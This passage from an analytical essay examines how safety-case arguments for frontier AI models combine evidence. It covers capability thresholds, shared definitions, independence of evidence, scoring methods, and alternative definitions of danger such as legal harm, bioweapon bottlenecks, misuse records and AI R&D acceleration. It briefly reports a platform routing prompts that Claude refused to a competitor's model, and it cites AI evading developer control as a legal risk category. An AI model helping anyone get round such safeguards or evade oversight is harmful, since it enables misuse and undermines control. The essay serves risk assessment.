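An invented example shows how quickly the limit takes effect. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold. Models above the threshold are dangerous 80% of the time, and models below it are dangerous 5% of the time (the miss rate). The initial probability that the model is dangerous is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. Suppose also that each leg gives a reassuring result that is five times as likely for a model below the threshold as for one above it,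 and that the legs' measurement errors are independent.

The first leg divides the odds of D by five, from 30:70 to 6:70, so the probability of D falls to 7.9%. The doubt becomes 0.079 × 0.8 + 0.921 × 0.05, or 10.9%. The table continues the calculation, and its last column shows how strongly each new leg counts against H itself, given the legs before it.

| Shared legs | Probability of being above the threshold | Probability of being dangerous | Strength of the latest leg as evidence about danger |
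|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 27.5% | – |
| 1 | 7.9% | 10.9% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 6.3% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 5.3% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 5.05% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 1.01 to 1 |

The first two legs are well worth adding because they reduce the doubt from 27.5% to 6.3%. Further legs let the developer measure the model's position relative to the threshold more precisely, but nearly all the remaining doubt is about the threshold itself.

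A reviewer who overlooked the shared definition would treat the four legs as independent evidence about H, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. That would divide the initial odds of danger by 625 and leave a doubt of 0.06%, but the correct figure is more than 80 times higher.

A fifth leg that bore on H directly, also by 5 to 1, would cut the doubt from 5.05% to about 1.05%, while a fifth shared leg would cut it only to 5.01%. One shared leg and one direct leg together leave a doubt of 2.4%, which is lower than the doubt left by any number of shared legs.

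The real miss rate may be well above or below 5%, since the biology trials of novices can't supply an estimate. The rate also varies between models. For a model as weak as GPT-2, a score far below the threshold rules out danger under almost any definition, so the evidence no longer bears on danger only through D.

A reviewer who is unsure about the definition can still use the formula. Suppose the definition has a 90% chance of being good, with a miss rate of 1%, and a 10% chance of being poor, with a miss rate of 41%. The average is again 5%, so the limit for a single model stays the same. But if a developer clears ten models with this definition, the ten 5% risks are correlated. If the definition is poor, about four of the ten models are dangerous, and every leg that shares the definition will have cleared them.

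In this version, evidence about the definition itself is also valuable. A study showing that the definition was good would reduce the limit from 5% to 1% for all ten models, even if it tested none of them.

### Sharing a claim and sharing an assumption

An engineer could object that findings need a common definition to be legs of the same argument. If one finding is about hacking and another is about viruses, they don't support the same conclusion and can't be combined.

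The legs need a common claim, which can be H. Bloomfield and Littlewood give an example in which testing supports the claim that software rarely fails, while a mathematical proof supports the claim that it has no faults. The two findings use different measures, but both support the overall claim that the software is reliable enough. If there is 10% doubt about each leg's assumptions, 10% doubt about the test evidence, and no dependence between the assumptions, testing alone gives 81% confidence, the proof alone gives 90%, and both together give 98.1%.

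A shared assumption that D captures H limits how much confidence the legs add. In the garden example, the weak grip and the failed latch test both rely on a similar assumption, that the gate is the only way out, but an inability to walk doesn't.

H needs a definition too, as the engineer might reply, and a mistake in it would affect every leg. If a developer counts only attacks that kill a thousand people, no leg will cover an attack that kills three hundred. But a dispute over that number is mainly about which outcomes are unacceptable, and more evidence about the model couldn't settle it. D adds the factual assumption that only models with certain abilities can cause those outcomes, and evidence can show that assumption to be wrong.

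Many real legs share only part of a definition. The filter for viral proteins, for example, relies on a threat model but not on the proxy tasks. To see the effect of partial sharing, suppose that the 5% miss rate in the invented example consists of 2 percentage points from cases where the threat model is wrong and 3 from cases where the threat model is right but the proxy tasks or the cut-off are wrong.

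After four fully shared legs, the developer adds a leg that relies only on the threat model. A reassuring result from this leg is again five times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one that the proxy tasks missed. But it is just as likely for a model that is dangerous in a way the threat model does not cover as for a safe one.

| What the fifth leg shares with the other four | Doubt after adding it | Limit with many more legs like it |
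|---|---|---|
| Threat model, proxy tasks and cut-off | 5.01% | 5% |
| Threat model only | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| None of these | 1.05% | Close to 0% |

The partly independent leg removes almost half of the remaining doubt. So a developer who can't find a fully independent leg can still gain a lot from one that avoids the proxy tasks. How much such a leg adds depends on where the definition is most likely to be wrong. This one would add little if most of the risk of error lay in the threat model.

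### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Using different people and methods doesn't guarantee independence either, even when the definition is correct. The best-known evidence comes from software in the 1980s, when some engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote on each output. If the programs failed independently, two would rarely be wrong at once.

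Knight and Leveson reported a large test of this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases.

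Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted 28th program. Six of the 27 never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000.

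Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults behind these coincident failures. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. More surprisingly, the same unusual inputs sometimes triggered quite different mistakes in different programs, so those programs failed together. Brilliant and her colleagues concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such failures.

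Flaws in the specification don't explain these results. Knight and Leveson had revised it carefully after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities, and they counted a program as failing only if it disagreed with the trusted program, which also followed the launch system's requirements. If those requirements had been wrong, all 28 programs could have given the same wrong answer, and it wouldn't have counted as a failure. So the experiment probably shows less dependence than a real system would have, because it leaves out errors in the requirements, which the programs were most certain to share.

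Different legs of an inability argument may likewise fail on the same difficult cases. A keyword filter, a quiz and a reviewer of the model's features might all miss a dangerous method that can be described in everyday language, though for different reasons. The invented example above assumes independent measurement errors, so it may overstate how quickly the doubt approaches its limit.

The comparison is limited because the programmers were all students solving one problem in one programming language. A data filter and a circuit-tracing graph differ far more than two such programs do, so their errors may coincide less often.

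### Scoring a whole safety case

A safety case also contains many claims that all have to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how this affects confidence in the cyberattack template of Goemans and colleagues. They used one small part of the template, the claim that the developer can take a model offline within seven days of a novel attack. To do so, the developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more.

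Counting the supporting side-claims, this part of the template has seven components. If they are independent, the developer has to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the whole. With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for each component, overall confidence is about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives zero for the same values. Barrett and colleagues note that under both methods, a more thorough safety case, with more claims written out, tends to score lower than a careless one.

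They also point out that the components aren't really independent, since the same team, budget and research may support all of them. Here, though, dependence has the opposite effect from the one it has on alternative legs. Suppose there are two components, each with 90% confidence:

| | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Both have to hold | 81% | 90% |
| Either one is enough | 99% | 90% |

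A common cause that makes two legs of a safety case tend to succeed or fail together helps when both legs have to hold, but hurts when either is enough, because the second leg is then valuable for its independence from the first. A reviewer therefore has to know how the legs fit together before deciding whether a common cause strengthens or weakens the case.

Barrett and colleagues left arguments with several diverse legs to future work. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) gives rules for scoring them. Barrett and colleagues had used the earlier scoring rules of Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend those rules for general use. The new rules depend on how the claims are related.

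If legs are diverse and independent, reviewers multiply the doubts about each leg. Three legs with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% have doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.003, so the combined confidence is 99.7%. If the legs are fully dependent, reviewers keep only the highest of the three confidence figures, 90%. The doubt is then 0.1, more than 30 times as large with the same evidence.

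In the invented example, each of the four legs that share a definition leaves a doubt of 10.9% on its own. Together they leave a doubt of 5.05%, because their measurement errors are independent but their definition error is the same. Multiplying the four doubts gives about 0.014%, which is far too low, and treating the legs as fully dependent gives 10.9%, which is too high. A reviewer who had to choose one of these two rules would be much safer with the second.

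Bloomfield and Rushby also include a check on diversity. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the program gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but if the reviewer is only 90% sure that the two methods are diverse enough, overall confidence falls to 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. That figure seems too low, because a lack of diversity would make the second leg redundant without making the first one worthless.

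The harsh calculation is more accurate for legs that share a definition. If the threshold doesn't capture the danger, the first leg loses most of its value and the second is redundant. Multiplying by the reviewer's confidence in the threshold is therefore a reasonable approximation, and it gives about the same limit as the miss rate does.

The new rules don't help with the seven-day claim. Each of its three steps depends on the success of the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the confidences is exactly right here. They get about 22% when they leave out the side-claim that joins the steps. Adding a second way to detect attacks would raise confidence in detection, but the developer would still have to revise the safety case and shut the model down in time.

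How much remaining doubt a developer can tolerate depends on the harm. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider an expert who claims that a system's probability of failure is below y, but sees a probability x that this claim is wrong. In the worst case, a system that violates the claim always fails, so the overall probability of failure could be almost x + y − xy. An expert who claims a probability of failure below 1 in 10,000 would therefore need 99.91% confidence in that claim to guarantee an overall probability below 1 in 1,000.

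A milder assumption than the worst case leads to a similar problem. Suppose legs that share a definition leave a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a one in a thousand chance per year of killing a thousand or more people. The overall chance is then one in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times Buhl and colleagues' sample objective of one in ten million. Adding more legs that use the same definition would hardly lower that chance.

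Checking the specification can reduce doubt that further tests can't. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a Bayesian network similar to Littlewood and Wright's, using numbers they say they made up. In the first version, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the oracle is unreliable. They then require the specification to score well on a separate assessment of whether people can derive good tests from it. With no further tests of the program, the chance that an incorrect program passes falls to 13%, and the doubt about a program that has passed falls from 0.51% to 0.15%.

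## Definitions of harm and uplift that do not start from a test

To check a capability threshold, developers need a definition of danger that didn't come from the threshold or its proxy tasks. Engineers checking a specification similarly need some idea of what the program should do that didn't come from the specification. One leg of the argument built on such a definition can remove doubt that would remain with any number of legs that share a definition. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had many tests of qualities such as anxiety but no agreed standard for judging the tests.

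### What independence requires

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to validate a test when there is no accepted measure to compare it with. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions that link it to other constructs and to observations. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, scores should rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and researchers have to find out which.

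A network for the ability to help build a biological weapon might predict that people using the model get past steps where earlier attempts failed, and that trained biologists who want help prefer it to weaker models. Finding that a probe built from a quiz agrees with that quiz adds very little to the network.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare the correlations. Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Suppose researchers gave many AI models a quiz in each of two fields, then measured how much each model helped people with practical work in those fields. The correlations below are invented.

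| | Biology quiz | Hacking quiz | Biology practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking quiz | 0.8 | | |
| Biology practical | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Hacking practical | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Scores on the biology quiz correlate much more with scores on the hacking quiz than with performance in practical biology work, so much of what the biology quiz measures must be something both quizzes share, such as general ability or skill at answering quiz questions. With real models the comparison would be hard to interpret, because a single summary number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues collected. Scores on almost any two tests of AI models will correlate to some extent, so a correlation is weak evidence that either test measures danger.

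These ideas suggest three conditions for an independent definition:

1. People can state it without naming a test.
2. They can check it by some means other than that test.
3. It could contradict the test.

The parents in the garden example could define the danger as the boy ending up in the road. That definition doesn't mention the latch, and a neighbor could check it by looking out of the window. It would contradict the latch test if the boy failed every day to open the latch but still ended up in the road.

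The conditions don't rule out testing. A developer may well need a test to find out whether a model meets an independent definition, but the definition determines what goes into the test. A definition is no longer independent once it comes to mean whatever the existing test measures. Each candidate definition below therefore needs to be checked for places where it depends on test scores.

### Deaths and dollars in the law

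The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by its outcome. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also play one of a few listed roles in the incident. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, these include giving expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, and evading its developer's control.

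New York now uses nearly the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final version aligns some key definitions with California's, including the limits of fifty people and one billion dollars. The version lawmakers passed in 2025 had set the first limit at 100 people. They lowered it to match California's law, not in response to any test result.

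The outcome half of this definition meets all three conditions. Anyone can count deaths without knowing what a proxy task is, and the count can contradict a test result. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to plan attacks with at least 100 casualties. An attack that seriously injured 70 people would fall below that minimum but would be a catastrophe under both state laws. A developer who relied on the study might therefore call a model safe even though it could help cause such an attack.

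But a developer can't tell from the outcome half which models could cause such an incident. The other half, about what the model does, has to supply that link, and it brings back much of what the outcome half left out, because somebody has to decide what counts as "expert-level" assistance. A developer who adopted Gupta and colleagues' rule for expert-level instruction would in practice be using a test score to apply the legal definition.

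"Materially contribute" is harder still, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. SB 53 settles part of this question by excluding risks from publicly accessible information, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The exclusion makes sense for a model that repeats a textbook, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that explains public information to a particular beginner with a particular problem. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of a model's help lies in applying information that was already available.

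### Expected harm as a calculation

A quantitative risk model tries to supply the missing link between a model and an outcome. In the simplest kind, analysts multiply four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If an AI model lets each group make three times as many attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected annual loss becomes $90 million. This could happen without any group reaching a higher tier of skill, so the model might have provided no uplift under the definition in the cyberattack template of Goemans and colleagues.

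A developer can also compare an expected loss with its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should state this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, because a company that doesn't state one still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine an implicit tolerance. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining their tolerance.

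In principle, this approach meets the three conditions. The four quantities don't refer to any test, analysts can estimate the starting values from police records or insurance claims, and the result could contradict that of a hacking exercise. But it is hard to estimate how much a particular AI model changes each quantity.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used a standard catalog of attackers' techniques to divide each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. The researchers then combined these estimates by simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from each estimate's range to get a range for the total.

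In the step that matters most, the human and simulated experts had to translate scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, into values for the quantities in the risk models. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, the same kind of proxy task that the cyberattack template uses. BountyBench is closer to practice because its tasks come from real flaws that companies paid rewards for, but it still tests technical skill with software.

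If neither benchmark reflects a model's ability to write a convincing phishing email, a model that made fraud much easier could still score low and receive a low estimate of expected harm. Experts might correct for this from their own knowledge, so the method depends less on the tests than a probe trained on an answer key does. But the method is meant to predict harm from benchmark performance, so its estimates necessarily share some of the benchmarks' gaps, which are easy to overlook when the result is a dollar figure.

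Analysts could estimate the AI factors from changes in real attacks instead of relying on experts to translate test scores into harm. They could compare how often attacks succeeded before and after a capable model became available, preferably with a type of attack the model can't help with as a control. This would be slow, and the change in success rates would also reflect defenders' use of AI. But it would at least show whether the experts' translation had been roughly right for older models.

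### What stopped people before AI

Another way to define danger is to ask why so few people have carried out mass attacks with biological weapons, and whether a model removes those reasons. Past attempts suggest possible answers, and they predate every AI benchmark.

Two cases show how different the answers can be. The historical review in *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* opens with followers of the Rajneeshee cult, who contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was far more ambitious, but according to the research summary *Bioweapons*, it failed to deploy anthrax or botulinum toxin despite having $1 billion and scientists with PhDs. Investigators later found that the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain that doesn't make people ill.

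Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientific training, but they weren't enough. A quiz about growing and spraying bacteria wouldn't have revealed what held the cult back, since its members managed to grow and spray something. A bottleneck like this meets the third condition well because it can show that a test focused on the wrong step.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold already describes a bottleneck, the scarcity of experts, and doesn't mention a test. But Anthropic relied on test results, such as the bacteriophage task and graders' marks for feasibility, to decide whether Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. Defining the threshold this way is still better than starting from the task, because a critic can argue that the task doesn't capture expert scarcity, which wouldn't be a valid objection if the threshold were defined as a quiz score.

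In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes definitions that rely even less on tests. He describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of a pandemic. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

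He wants similar triggers for AI, including evidence that somebody without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgment, an order placed with a DNA synthesis company for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He points out that none of these triggers is merely an AI answering a dangerous question.

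A synthesis company could notice the second trigger without testing a model. Panjabi expects independent evaluators to look for the first trigger by testing models before release, but the barrier would determine what those tests cover. The main weakness is that "substantially reduced" is vague. It leaves about as much room for judgment as "meaningful uplift", and the people who run the tests would have to decide what counts.

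Historical evidence also has gaps. Few groups have tried, those that failed are easier to study than any that stayed secret, and all of them used the methods of their time. Gupta and colleagues used a record of 3 successes in 42 radiological plots, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. A model might also open a route that nobody had tried, and the old bottlenecks would then no longer matter. Bottlenecks are therefore a good basis for evidence about known kinds of attack, but a poor one for the novel attacks that worried Goemans and colleagues.

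### Records of misuse

Developers can see some of what people do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers eight months of investigations, describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other cases involved a grant application on orthopoxviruses (the group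 that includes smallpox), a collection of venom toxins, and the redesign of toxins for a national research program.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the researchers meant harm. The biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that the cases can't establish a link to a weapons program, because all the pathogens are current threats to public health and scientists may evade access controls just to use better tools. The cases record possible misuse, and no weapon or injury is known to have resulted.

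Even so, these cases can show that a definition is too narrow. Much of the testing described so far concerns novices, and Anthropic's biological classifier is meant to keep novices from developing known weapons. The people in these cases were working scientists, some with laboratories and state funding. As designed, the classifier let the work on venoms and toxins through almost unimpeded, because it concerned novel compounds. A threat model limited to novices and known weapons wouldn't have covered these cases.

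The cyberattack cases more directly contradict the definition by Goemans and colleagues. For these attacks, Anthropic treats uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one case, attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The skill tiers in that definition leave out this kind of help.

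These records are a very selective sample, for several reasons:

- Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and says they aren't typical of misuse.
- It found about 35 research efforts in a 30-day sweep, most of them ordinary civilian science, but the sweep covered activity linked to state institutions. A search of that kind will mostly find professionals, so the lack of novices proves little.
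- Some traffic went through services that don't retain the content, and some of the users had other companies' models to fall back on.
- Nobody at Anthropic can see what people do with a model that runs on their own computers.

The last point makes such records nearly useless to the developer of an open-weight model. Closed models have a similar problem, because an inability argument is about a model without safeguards, while the records come from models with them. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one in which a company was copying a model's abilities. This may show that the safeguards worked, but it isn't evidence that the models couldn't have helped.

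A lack of detected cases is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of leading to a detected case within a year. After a year without a case, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 4%. A detected case would change this estimate much more, but by then the harm might have happened.

Investigators also rely on test results when they judge how much the model helped. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher had received limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and help with planning studies. It based this estimate partly on reading the exchanges, but also called it consistent with its belief that the two models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, can't do expert-level biology. If the tests behind that belief missed something, the estimate could have missed it too. Investigators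 could reduce this dependence by asking outside biologists to judge the exchanges without telling them which model produced them.

### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

If the danger is that AI makes AI progress much faster, developers can measure something close to the outcome by tracking the rate of progress. Anthropic's threshold is based on this rate. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model development effort crosses the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI rather than to more computing power.

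Between August and October 2026, METR examined how close Anthropic was. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team's access included performance data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. This is much better access than an outside tester normally gets. But the public can't check most of the result, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

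The published part rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from the assessment:

| Measure | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
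| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. On the simplest reading, progress had sped up to 1.9 times its old rate, and AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The threshold doesn't depend on a test of whether a model can do research, so it meets the first condition. The assessment also shows that the definition can conflict with a developer's own judgment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the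 July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

An independent definition doesn't remove measurement error. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so this evidence alone can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

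The second condition is harder to judge because the published measure, the AECI, is made of benchmark scores. But while a normal capability test measures whether a model can do research, the AECI measures the models that the research produces, much as a headteacher might judge a new teaching method by the pupils' marks without testing the teacher. If Anthropic's tests of research ability had been badly chosen, the AECI could still have risen faster and revealed the mistake.

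Benchmarks can still mislead as a measure of progress. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of questions that its models can't answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks later, presents a wider set of METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. If progress on work that requires judgment has sped up less than progress on coding, an index built from easily graded tasks will overstate the overall acceleration.

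Asking researchers how much faster they work may be a worse alternative. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Earlier research by METR had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even accurate answers would measure a different quantity. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose capability grows at a rate a + c, where better methods contribute a and more training compute contributes c. To double the total rate while c stays the same, the contribution from methods has to rise from a to 2a + c. That is three times its original value if methods and compute contributed equally at first, and 2.5 times if methods contributed twice as much as compute.

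Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, researchers have to work n² times as fast to produce n times the progress. For an n between 2 and 3, that means 4 to 9 times as fast, and Cotra's estimate rises to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The formula is simple and the estimate very uncertain, but they show why a developer has to state whether a threshold concerns researchers' speed or overall progress, since a company's researchers could be working ten times as fast while its progress is only twice as fast.

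The main drawback for an inability argument is that the measurement describes a company over a year rather than one model. By the time progress has doubled, several models have contributed and people are already using them. A developer could use the result to check whether past tests of research ability predicted the acceleration, but not to show before release that a new model lacks the ability.

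### Comparison with models already public

Some developers ask whether a new model adds anything to what people can already use, which avoids the question of how much help is too much. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI aimed to keep K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. This approach makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equally useful one.

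Whether such a definition is independent of a test depends on how the developer compares the models. Reflection used scores for written plans, and Moonshot used an in-house hacking test. If a test leaves out an important kind of help for both models, the comparison will miss any difference in that help, even a large one. Replacing a fixed cut-off with another model's score changes only the last step between the harm and the test result, and the choice of attackers and tasks stays the same.

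The standard also loosens as public models improve, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together this way. If each new model is allowed to raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the best public model, ten successive releases can multiply that chance by 2.6 without any developer breaking the rule.

California legislators avoided this problem in SB 53, which excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. Information available only from chatbots therefore still counts. A developer could use a similar fixed baseline by comparing each new model with textbooks, search engines and human advice. That would restore an absolute standard, and the developer would again have to decide how much help is too much.

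Investigators can also compare models without a shared test by watching which ones people choose. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case sent prompts that Claude would refuse to models with weaker safeguards, and the bird flu researcher made do with two of Anthropic's weakest models. If investigators saw people with worrying projects switch from their usual tools to a newly released open-weight model, they would have evidence that it offered something new, whatever its benchmark scores. However, price and convenience also influence these choices, and the evidence would come too late to prevent the release.

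### Which definitions can support a leg

An inability argument needs evidence about the particular model, and if the model is open-weight, the evidence must come before release. The table covers both requirements, along with where the definitions still depend on test scores.

| Definition | Where test scores come back in | About one model? | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal harm | Deciding what is "expert-level" or "material" help | No | Yes |
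| Quantitative risk model | Estimating how AI changes attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Historical bottlenecks | Finding out whether the model removes them | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse records | Judging how much the model helped | Sometimes | No |
| Measured acceleration | Benchmarks that track progress | No | No |
| Comparison with public models | Usually the comparison itself | Yes | Yes |

Misuse records and measured acceleration are the most able to surprise a developer because both come from events outside a test. But they become available late, so they are better suited to checking a definition than to clearing a model. Risk models and comparisons with public models are available in time, but the developers who use them have relied on ordinary test scores.

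Historical bottlenecks offer the best compromise. Researchers need a test to tell whether a model removes a bottleneck, but they can base that test on the history and compare its results with the existing benchmark's.

### Rewriting the claim for filtered training data

The leg based on training data shows what this would involve. A developer who relied on a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* could claim roughly this:

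*We removed documents related to WMDP-Bio from the training data, and the model scores no better than chance on WMDP-Bio questions.*

With a definition based on bottlenecks, the claim would become:

*We removed this material from the training data, and access to the model does not help people get past the steps at which earlier attempts to make biological weapons failed.*

The second claim is much harder to support, partly because it concerns what people achieve. A suitable study could have six steps:

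1. Historians and weapons inspectors list the steps at which past attempts failed, without seeing any AI benchmark.
2. Biosafety specialists choose a harmless laboratory task that presents a similar difficulty for each step.
3. The developer trains two models of the same size, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.
4. Researchers record both models' WMDP-Bio scores and publish what they expect to find.
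5. They recruit novices and trained biologists, and randomly assign each person to the filtered model, the unfiltered model or the internet alone.
6. Staff who don't know which group a person was in judge the physical result.

The group with the unfiltered model is essential because, if its members did no better than the internet group, the tasks might be ones that no model of that size could help with, and there would be no reason to credit the filter. The trained biologists matter because the scientists in Anthropic's five cases weren't novices.

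The study has to be large enough to rule out a worrying effect, because failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. With a success rate as low as in Active Site's trial, researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, assuming the model has no effect. That is more than twice as many as Active Site had. If the specialists chose tasks that a fifth of people could complete unaided, about 50 people per group would be enough. The study would need separate groups of that size for novices and for biologists, because a model could help one and not the other.

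The harmless tasks would still be proxies, and the specialists might choose them badly, but those mistakes would be unlikely to match the gaps in WMDP-Bio. If people with the filtered model did better than the internet group even though the model scored at chance on the benchmark, the developer would have found a definition error before release. If only people with the unfiltered model did better than the internet group, the developer could make the second claim for the bottlenecks on the historians' list.
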